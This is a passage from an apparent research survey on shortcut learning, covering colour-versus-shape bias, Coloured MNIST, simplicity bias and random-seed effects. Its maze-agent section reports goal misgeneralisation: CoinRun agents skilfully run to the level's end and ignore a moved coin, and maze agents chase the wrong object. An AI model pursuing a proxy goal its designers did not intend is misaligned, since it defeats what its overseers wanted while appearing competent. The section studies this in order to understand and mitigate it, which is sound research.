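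Other researchers have also objected to that test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the texture images also contain colour and parts of the original object's outline. The people tested for comparison chose their answers from a set of silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that conflict inputs measure which feature dominates when two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. For that reason, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports a network's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately from its preference between them.

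The first objection doesn't apply to the coloured toy shapes, since a plain colour contains no trace of a shape. The distinction between dominance and dependence also matters less for them, because the practical question about a red square is which feature dominates.

### Coloured MNIST

In DSprites, colour and shape were equally good predictors. The best-known toy dataset of this kind makes colour the better one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from the MNIST digits in three steps:

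1. Digits from 0 to 4 receive the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 receive the label 1.
2. A random quarter of these labels change to the other value, and the result is the final label.
3. Pictures with the final label 1 become red and those with 0 become green, except that a fixed share receive the opposite colour.

The share in the third step is 20% in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set. The digit is the intended feature, and colour is the spurious one. Because of the second step, even a rule that identifies every digit correctly will not match a quarter of the final labels.

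| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Both together | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Digit, read perfectly | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

No combination of the two features beats the 85% training accuracy of colour alone. The label noise and the colour swaps are independent, so colour and digit are both right on 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of the training pictures and both wrong on 3.75%. They conflict on the remaining 32.5%, with colour right on 21.25% of all pictures and the digit on 11.25%, so colour is right in about two out of three conflicts. The most accurate rule therefore always predicts the label that matches the colour, though the digit can make that prediction more or less certain.

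Arjovsky and colleagues trained small feed-forward networks on the two training sets together. Over ten runs, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, far below the 50% of random guessing. The training figure is slightly above 85%, which suggests that the networks memorised some individual pictures. The test figure is what one would expect from a network that follows colour on about 89% of conflict inputs and the digit on the other 11%. (Following the digit on a share a of them gives a test accuracy of 0.10 + 0.65a.)

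Networks of the same kind that were given grey versions of the pictures scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% limit. Difficulty in reading the digits therefore does not explain why the networks given coloured pictures did poorly.

### An error by the learner or by the data?

Relying on colour in Coloured MNIST is reasonable given the training data. A statistician who knew the exact training distribution, but not the test distribution, would rely on it too. Arjovsky and colleagues say they built the dataset so that any method that only minimises training error will tend to exploit colour.

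*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) makes the point with a second dataset, MCOLOR. When its training sets are merged, colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit 75%, as in Coloured MNIST. In the MCOLOR test set, colour still matches the label 85% of the time but the digit matches only 10%, so a colour rule works and a digit rule fails. Since the merged training data are statistically identical in the two datasets, a learner cannot work out from them which test to expect. Geirhos and colleagues wrote more generally that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

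Pezeshki and colleagues report that networks given ordinary training scored 37% on the Coloured MNIST test and 85% on the MCOLOR test. Networks that behave identically could not produce both scores. A network that scores 37% on Coloured MNIST follows the digit on about 42% of conflict inputs, so it would score only about 54% on MCOLOR. Something other than the merged data must have differed, perhaps the training settings. The logical argument does not depend on these scores.

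Colour is visibly less stable than the digit across the two original training sets. It matches the label 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other, while the digit matches 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training merges the sets and loses this information, so the mistake, if there is one, is the decision to merge them. Arjovsky and colleagues designed their training method to use the difference between the sets.

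*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) compares the original dataset with a variant that has no label noise. In the variant, the digit fully determines the label, so a rule based on the digit alone classifies every training and test picture correctly. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 16.8% on the original test and 60.3% on the variant, so noise in the data accounts for much of the failure. But they still misclassified about 40% of the variant's test pictures when a perfect rule was available, which suggests that the learner is also at fault.

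Ahuja and colleagues consider the noise-free case more realistic, because people who label photographs usually look at the object and ignore the background. The original Coloured MNIST is closer to the case where the object is blurred and an annotator might rely on the background.

Label noise alone can also shift a network towards the spurious feature. A network with enough weights can reach almost zero training loss using either feature if it memorises the exceptions. Without noise, the intended feature has an advantage because it has no exceptions. Random label errors create exceptions for both features and shrink that advantage. In experiments in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), classifiers relied more on the spurious feature as label noise increased, and errors grew most on examples where the two features disagreed. Collecting more data reduced these errors even though the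 noise remained.

When colour and shape are completely correlated in the training data, both rules fit the data equally well, so neither side has made an error in this sense. Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with the easy and hard features is the clearest example of an error by the learner, because the network favoured the easy feature even though the hard one predicted the training labels better.

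### People given new objects

Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their apparent colour vision disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, ran a conflict test on people and networks with the same pictures. Each picture showed an unfamiliar figure made of small coloured patches, arranged in five straight segments. The arrangement of the segments, the figure's shape, always predicted which of five categories it belonged to, and so did a second feature that differed between experiments. In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training pictures for one second each and learned after every answer whether it was right.

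There were four kinds of test pictures: some had both features as in training, some had the shape of one category and the second feature of another, some had only the shape, and some had only the second feature. Someone who relies on shape does well on all but the last kind, where they guess. Malhotra and colleagues gave the same task to ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs.

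In a separate experiment, groups of ten people learned categories from the second feature alone, without any consistent shape. The third column of the table gives their accuracy, and guessing would score 20%.

| Second feature | What people followed when shape also predicted the category | People's accuracy without a shape | What the network favoured over shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and colour of one patch | Shape | 17% | The patch |
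| Colour of one segment | Shape | 21% | The segment's colour |
| Average size of the patches | Shape | 52% | Patch size |
| Colour of the whole figure | Shape (12 people) or colour (13 people) | 99% | Colour |

People also ignore features that predict the answer perfectly. In the first three experiments, people did no better than chance on pictures that had only the second feature. The network did well on those pictures in all four experiments. It also learned something about shape in the first three, but its accuracy on pictures with shape alone was at chance when the whole figure's colour predicted the category.

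The experiment with whole-figure colour is the most similar to the red square example. People split almost evenly between the colour rule and the shape rule, and hardly anyone learned both. Relying on colour is therefore not unique to networks. Unlike the people, though, nearly all the DSprites networks chose the same rule.

Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less reliable, so that it predicted the category in only 80% of the training pictures, while the second feature still predicted it in all of them. In the first three experiments, people continued to rely on shape and remained at chance on the second feature. In the fourth, the number who relied on shape fell from 12 to 7. The network switched almost entirely to the second feature in every experiment.

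Limited memory seems to be part of the reason people fail to learn categories from the colour of one segment. They would have to remember five colours per picture and compare them across many pictures. In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people which feature to look for, showed each picture for three seconds and offered a larger bonus. People still could not learn the categories from one segment's colour or one patch's position. A network has no such memory limit and can go through its 2,000 training pictures many times.

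The participants had a lifetime of experience in which shape usually identifies objects, so Malhotra and colleagues tried to give the network comparable training. They started with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with altered textures, which encourages the use of shape. This network used shape more than the ordinary version did, but it again relied on the second feature when that feature was the better predictor. It did so even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last.

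## Why colour usually wins

In the DSprites experiments, colour and shape predicted the training labels equally well, yet nearly every network relied on colour. Researchers have proposed that colour takes up more of the input, requires a simpler rule, is used by a larger share of the possible weight settings, or is quicker to learn. These explanations overlap, but some experiments distinguish between them.

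### A classifier with two weights

Suppose that a classifier receives only two numbers. The first is +3 for green and −3 for red, and the second is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Every green square is then (3, 1) and every red circle is (−3, −1). The classifier computes the score

w₁·colour + w₂·shape

and answers "square" if the score is positive. It gives green squares a score of exactly 1 and red circles exactly −1 whenever 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including the three in the table. The size of the weights is √(w₁² + w₂²).

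| Rule | w₁ | w₂ | Size of weights | Green square | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Shape only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smallest weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, finds the smallest weights that fit the training data. Each step adds a multiple of a training input, and all training inputs lie along the direction (3, 1), so w₁ is always three times w₂. Colour therefore has both the larger weight and the larger input, and it contributes 0.9 to the score of a green square while shape contributes 0.1. For a red square, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the score matches the colour with a magnitude of 0.8, close to the 1.0 for an ordinary picture.

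Large starting weights can change this result, because training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to (3, 1). From a start at (−0.2, 0.6), gradient descent ends at (0.1, 0.7), which gives a red square a score of +0.4, so the classifier answers "square". Cross-entropy eventually removes this effect. Larger scores always lower the loss, so the weights keep growing along (3, 1) until the starting weights no longer affect the answer.

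If the colour and shape inputs were the same size, the smallest weights would be 0.5 each and the red square would score zero. Colour wins in this classifier only because it is encoded as the larger number.

### How much of the input colour takes up

Real networks receive pixels, so the size of a feature has to be measured in pixel values. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) did this for a version of Coloured MNIST in which 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green. The difference between the average red and the average green picture accounted for 25.43% of the total variance between pictures, and the difference between the average low and the average high digit accounted for 16.61%.

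These two shares overlap, which makes colour's advantage look much smaller than it is. Low digits are mostly red, so the average low digit differs from the average high digit in colour by 80% of the full colour difference (90% minus 10%). This alone gives the digit a share of 0.8² × 25% = 16%. Without the overlap, colour accounts for about 25% of the variance and the digit for less than 1%.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of size more directly in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. The two features were the colours of a circle and a square in each picture, and only the size of the objects differed. When both colours predicted the label 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger object. With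 the circle four times as large as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour even when that colour was the worse predictor.

Size also mattered in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each raised that accuracy.

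### Linear and non-linear networks

Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability, and their linear networks showed little bias in experiments. In those experiments, the features were noisy and sometimes disagreed, so a single linear rule was best. Making colour three times as large then makes that rule's weight on colour a third as large, and the predictions stay the same. The two-weight example does show a bias, because colour and shape never disagree in its training data. Many rules are therefore equally good, and the sizes of the features determine which one the network learns.

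The proof assumes almost no noise, and in that case the two results agree. The linear solution in the theorem weights each feature by the square of its size, which gives 9 to 1 for sizes 3 and 1, as in the two-weight example. This counts as unbiased under the theorem's measure of bias. A very wide network's output is a mixture of certain component functions, and the measure tracks how that mixture changes when a feature becomes more available. A linear network has only one component here, so its mixture cannot change.

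The ReLU network in the theorem has two components, and it is biased towards the feature with the larger value of a·μ. Here a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less predictive feature should therefore dominate once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its strength, and it relies on an approximation to the ReLU network.

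In one experiment, one feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the less predictive feature was amplified 64 times. Deeper networks had a larger bias towards the amplified feature. In a separate comparison with equally predictive features, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks trained on the same data.

### Simpler rules

Size cannot explain every preference. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with lists of zeros and ones, the easy and hard features each took up half the list, and the network still favoured the easy one when it was the worse predictor.

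*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs only one threshold. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so a classifier needs several pieces. One of the paper's datasets had a linear feature and many 5-slab features, and another had a 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features.

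The trained networks used only the simplest feature to tell the two classes apart. Randomising that feature reduced their ranking of the classes to chance, an AUROC of 50%, while randomising all the other features left it perfect, at 100%. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features made no difference.

These datasets were built so that their features are easy to define. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used such data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. Their paper rigorously defines the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

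Scimeca and colleagues measured simplicity differently on the coloured DSprites pictures. They labelled the full set of pictures by one feature at a time and looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could fit those labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the size of the largest network they tried. The ResNet-20 had relied on the features in the same order when all four predicted the label.

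### How many weight settings follow colour

Scimeca and colleagues connect simplicity to the number of weight settings that implement a rule. According to a result they cite, the probability that randomly chosen weights compute a function f is at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Each extra unit of description length lowers this limit by a constant factor. If colour rules have shorter descriptions than shape rules, they may be far more common among all possible weight settings, and training would be more likely to end at one of them. This is an upper limit for random weights, though, and the number of parameters is only a rough stand-in for description length.

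To estimate how much of the weight space leads to each rule, researchers trained networks to follow a chosen feature, changed the weights by a random amount, and resumed training on pictures in which all the features indicated the same label. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large changes. Networks that had followed shape, size or orientation moved towards colour as the changes grew. Shape solutions withstood larger changes than size solutions, although shape is more complex by the parameter count, so resistance to weight changes does not perfectly match simplicity.

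They also constructed paths of near-zero training loss between a colour solution and an orientation solution. Networks along these paths relied on colour until close to the orientation end. The loss also rose more gently around colour solutions than around the others. This flatness is weaker evidence than the paths, because multiplying one ReLU layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten can change how steep the loss looks without changing any output.

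The experiments with changed weights cannot show whether a network that has lost its shape rule returns to colour because colour solutions are common or because colour is faster to learn. Training still uses gradient descent when it resumes, so either explanation is possible.

### Learning the easy feature first

In very wide networks, the training error splits into independent components, and each shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the component's eigenvalue. In a linear network, the components are directions in the input, and λ is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. If colour and shape varied independently with sizes 3 and 1, their eigenvalues would be 9 and 1. By the time the colour error had fallen by 95%, the shape error would have fallen by only 28%.

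Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that show the shortcut. The larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. One might expect the small clusters to catch up eventually, but Lim and colleagues show that they often do not. If the cluster averages are perpendicular and have length 1, a cluster with a share π of the data gets the weight

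π / (s + π)

where s is the average variance within the clusters. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91 when s = 0.01, but 0.47 and 0.09 when s = 1. The majority therefore dominates after training only if the examples are widely scattered.

Lim and colleagues also show that penalising large scores need not remove the shortcut. They prove that, as the penalty grows, a linear network approaches the solution for squared error, which still favours the larger clusters. A small ReLU network behaved the same way on four clusters of points. These results count against the explanation that shortcuts arise entirely because larger scores keep reducing the cross-entropy loss after every training example is classified correctly.

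The researchers found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on bird and face photographs. The labels the network had followed matched its high-eigenvalue components better than the true labels did. But they had chosen those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the comparison is partly circular.

### A proof for ReLU networks

These kernel results treat the network's features as fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer ReLU network that learns its features during training. An input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the XOR function, and neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, x₃, equals the label except in a share q of the examples. The other numbers are random.

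A rule based on x₁ and x₂ is always right, while a rule based on x₃ is wrong on the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network nevertheless follows x₃ if exceptions are rare enough (q much smaller than 1/log d). As d grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This holds even with about as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR if x₃ were uninformative.

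At first, the weights for both features grow exponentially, but those for x₃ have a head start. A unit can reduce the loss with x₃ alone, but it needs the right combination of x₁ and x₂ to use XOR, so the initial push on the XOR weights is weaker by a factor of about √d. Later, the network classifies the ordinary examples so confidently that they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Since these examples make up most of the data, most of the data then stops driving the growth of the XOR weights.

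The network learns the spurious feature faster here even though the intended feature has more of the input variance, since the XOR signal occupies two numbers and the spurious feature only one. In the circles and squares of Hermann and colleagues, the two features are equally simple, and the network favours the larger one. Size and simplicity therefore have separate effects, and colour has both advantages over shape in the squares-and-circles pictures.

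### When networks move on from the shortcut

If exceptions are common enough, the network can still learn the intended feature later. In simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar with 100 inputs and more frequent exceptions, the weights for x₃ first rose and then fell. Several units learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps, while others kept responding to x₃, so the network kept both features in separate groups of units.

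A simplified model of one unit shows how strongly this depends on the exceptions. Once the weight for x₃ has levelled off, the XOR weight grows at the rate

2q(1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/q)

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. It approaches zero as the exceptions disappear, so when the correlation is complete, training does not push the network to move on from colour.

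Li and colleagues observed this change on Coloured MNIST, where their networks learned colour early and relied mainly on the digit later. Adding random noise to the pictures made the networks rely more on colour, and training on smaller batches made them rely less on it. They explain the effect of batch size with a model from game theory, in which each training example is a player that strengthens either a colour subnetwork or a digit subnetwork. The players all end up strengthening the colour subnetwork when training uses all the data at once, and the digit subnetwork when it uses small batches.

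The measured accuracies only partly support the model. On new pictures with the same 90% correlation, networks scored 97.1% after full-batch training and 98.1% after training with batches of 128. A pure colour rule would score 90%. Even if all the errors were on conflict pictures, the full-batch networks classified at least 71% of those correctly, so they were not using colour alone.

The effect of batch size is also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on flat solutions. Researchers often argue that the noise in small batches steers training towards flat solutions, which would favour colour. But Scimeca and colleagues measured flatness on data without exceptions. Under partial correlation, a network that follows colour must also memorise the exceptions, and that solution may not be flat.

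In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the probability that a border's colour matched the photograph's class. They then tested the networks on photographs without borders.

| Border matches the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

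An accuracy of 10.2% is about chance with ten classes. When colour matched the class in 95% of the pictures, the one in twenty that didn't match was enough for the network to learn a good deal about the objects.

### Does weight decay help?

Truong and Truong attribute the move away from shortcuts to weight decay, a common training setting that continually shrinks all the weights. They assume that a shortcut needs larger weights than the intended rule, so weight decay gradually moves the network from the shortcut to the intended rule. The time this takes should be inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay.

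The two-weight example predicts the opposite. Its colour rule has weights of size 0.33 and its shape rule has weights of size 1, so shrinking the weights favours colour. The paper's main assumption is that shortcuts have the larger weights, but its explanation of why networks find shortcuts first relies on them having the smaller weights.

The paper's experiments give mixed results. In a six-layer network trained with 95% matching borders, accuracy without borders was 58–69% under weak weight decay, 55–58% under intermediate and 26–44% under strong. A ResNet-18 did best at the intermediate setting, as the theory predicts, with 78.1% compared with 73.9% and 74.7% at the other two. On face photographs, accuracy on the worst-classified group fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed below 10% at every setting. The predicted timing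 did not hold on CIFAR-10. Strong weight decay can also prevent a network from learning anything well, so low accuracy alone does not show that the network returned to the shortcut.

### Early training and later reversal

If networks keep what they learn first, starting their training on pictures with an unreliable shortcut might make them rely on it less. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* tested this with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks recognised the object in 30.5% of pictures whose texture conflicted with it if the textures in early training had matched the class 10% of the time, which is the chance rate, but in 8.8% if they had matched 75% of the time.

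The researchers then continued training on pictures with a highly predictive texture. The accuracy of the networks in the 10% group fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one pass through this data, and to zero after 48. These networks had still been poor at recognising objects, so relying on the texture was a quick way to reduce the loss.

Protection worked better in a simpler task with four shapes and four textures. A small convolutional network scored 5.6% on conflict pictures after ordinary training, but 81.2% if it had first trained on pictures with random textures. The benefit came from making the texture unreliable, since degrading the early pictures did not help much when the texture still predicted the label.

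### Where in the network the shortcut sits

A network that relies on a shortcut may have lost the intended feature, or may have kept it without using it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training different parts of a network on different data. Their "skewed" data contained a shortcut, such as a digit watermark on CIFAR-10 photographs. In their "clean" data, the same cue was unrelated to the label. They split four pretrained architectures into six blocks each and measured errors on clean pictures.

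The watermark shortcut raised a ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3% when it matched the class in nearly all training pictures. No single block accounted for the increase. But training only the last block on clean data, and the rest on skewed data, removed 67% to 88% of the added error, depending on the dataset and architecture. Most of the information about the intended feature was therefore still present just before the last block.

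In the reverse arrangement, training only the last block on skewed data, on top of blocks trained on clean data, added almost no error on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. This seems to conflict with the result of Malhotra and colleagues, whose network took up a shortcut when they trained only its last layer. A likely reason for the difference is that the watermark or background varied independently of the label in the clean data, so the blocks trained on it had learned to discard that feature. The network that Malhotra and colleagues froze had no such training, because it had never been trained on their figures.

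### Data, augmentation and texture bias

Some researchers think that texture and colour preferences come mainly from the training pictures. *Early Cue Precision* cites 2020 work by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith as evidence that data and augmentation can matter as much as architecture. Augmentation means randomly changing the training pictures, for example by cropping them or shifting their colours.

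Augmentation could change the outcome for the squares and circles. Random recolouring would put red squares with the label "square" into the training set, so the colour rule would no longer fit. The designer would be supplying the missing assumption that colour can change without changing the label. Random cropping might instead favour the colour rule, because a small crop can lose an object's outline but usually keeps its colour and texture.

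Recent tests support part of the objection, since whether a network follows a texture depends strongly on how often that texture matches the label. Texture shortcuts are not specific to convolutional networks. On the four shapes and textures in *Early Cue Precision*, a small vision transformer scored 3.8% on conflict pictures after ordinary training, close to the convolutional network's 5.6%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* also disputes the test that established texture bias.

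Architecture still made a difference in other tests. After training on pictures whose texture always matched the label, a small convolutional network recognised 3.2% of the digits in conflict pictures, while a small attention-based network recognised 48.0%. Hermann and colleagues also compared linear and non-linear networks on identical data, so the larger bias of the non-linear networks must have come from the networks themselves.

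## Colour channels and random seeds in maze agents

Nearly every network in the DSprites experiments followed colour, whatever its random starting weights. Maze-solving agents were less consistent. The first agents seemed to prefer colour to shape, but later experiments showed that an agent's choice depends on the exact colours in the test and on the random seed, the number that determines all the randomness in training.

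The maze agents in this section are neural networks that receive a picture of their surroundings and output a move. Reinforcement learning trains them by adjusting their weights so that moves leading to reward become more likely.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

In unfamiliar surroundings, an agent may lose its skills and get stuck, or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second case goal misgeneralisation.

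One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin. They also tested a version in which the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it got there, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall. Apparently, the part that chooses actions had learned "move right" as a substitute for the coin, while the part that estimates reward had learned "reach the wall".

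Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Other researchers have changed the training method, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) and *CoinRun* (2023). *CoinRun* lets an agent keep learning in the changed levels without rewards.

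Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues was a conflict test between colour and shape, with the two features on separate objects. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem, which has the training goal's colour, and a red line, which has its shape. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to get there.

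### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and noticed a flaw in it. The software shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased line objects about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. Some of the original preference for the gem may have come from mazes in which the agent could not see the red line.

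Their own maze was 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They used only pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue channels either fully on or fully off. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. The main experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent was tested on the same 1,000 new mazes.

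The researchers measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps, and an agent moving at random needed about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent with a full preference would score below 100%, because it can step on the other object by accident. When the researchers made one object invisible, an agent heading for the yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

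Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents kept their skill. If the agents had learned to look for yellow as people see it, changing the line from red to green should have made little difference.

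### Yellow as red plus green

The network receives yellow as red and green together. The table lists what each channel contains when the objects are on a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Blank |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Blank |
| Red line | Line | Blank | Blank |
| Green line | Blank | Line | Blank |
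| Blue line | Blank | Blank | Line |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. If it relies on green, a green line looks exactly like the training goal, while the yellow gem is equally bright but has the wrong shape, so the agent should choose the line. If the line is red, only the gem appears in the green channel, and the same agent should choose the gem. It would appear to follow shape in the first test and colour in the second, although it works the same way in both. An agent that relies on red should do the reverse.

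In the mazes with textured backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were not symmetric. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels, making objects easier to find in some channels than in others. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

A more direct test of the channel explanation compared two choices. An agent that relies on green should choose a green line over a red line, and also a yellow gem over a red line. The 100 agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly between the green and the red line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. In a linear regression, agents' preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the gem (R² = 0.56).

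The other 44% must have other causes. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel could not do this, because it could not see the red line. The researchers suggest that this agent had learned something about both the line's shape and the colour green. The regression also relates only two kinds of behaviour and uses no measurements from inside the network. Both tests include a red line, so anything that made an agent avoid red lines would raise both scores.

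The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since the yellow line looks the same as the goal in that channel, but the agents split about evenly, and this result remains unexplained. The added green may have deterred some agents. When offered a red line and a green or blue one, some of these agents chose red more than 80% of the time, which suggests they actively avoided the other line, possibly because they treated it as a wall.

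### Rare outliers among 512 agents

A white line is visible in all three colour channels, so an agent has more ways to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects in 1,000 mazes per pair. They then searched the results for unusual agents.

- Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
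- One agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.
- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. Reliance on the blue channel could explain this, because a yellow line is blank there.

With 1,000 mazes per test, chance shifts a score by only one or two percentage points, so a strong preference is not measurement noise. How often such agents arise is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90, and the researchers had searched 22 measurements per agent for anything odd. If the rate is 1 in 500, a batch of 100 agents has an 82% chance of containing no such agent.

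### Colour or channel?

An agent that relies on the green channel can't tell yellow things from green or white ones, as a person who prefers yellow can, because all three colours are equally bright in that channel. The original 89% result therefore shows how an agent chose between a yellow gem and a red line, and does not establish a general preference for colour over shape.

A classifier trained on green squares and red circles could likewise use the green channel, the red channel or both. In each case it would label a red square "circle", so testing it on a red square would not show which channel it uses. Testing it on a yellow square could, because yellow is bright in both channels. A classifier that used only green would label the yellow square "square", and one that used only red would label it "circle".

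Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one of 12 objects, such as a red cross, and then gave them choices between pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The paper attributes the greater influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks towards it. That explanation is incomplete at best, since convolutional networks followed colour in the DSprites experiments.

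Brown and Young also trained some agents on two goals in succession. An agent that had learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, so an agent's choices can reflect earlier training goals. Each agent in the study had only one seed, so the study cannot separate the effect of a particular training sequence from chance, although averaging over many sequences reduces this problem.

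The maze results may not carry over to photographs, where few objects have pure colours and most are visible in all three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape. Chance also has more influence in reinforcement learning than in classifier training, because an agent's early moves determine which pictures it learns from, while a classifier learns from a fixed set.

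### Image classifiers that differ only in their seed

Seeds also affect classifiers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with cases like Coloured MNIST, where the spurious feature improves training accuracy and all the trained models should therefore share the same defect. When training is underspecified, the defects can differ between training runs.

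Fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

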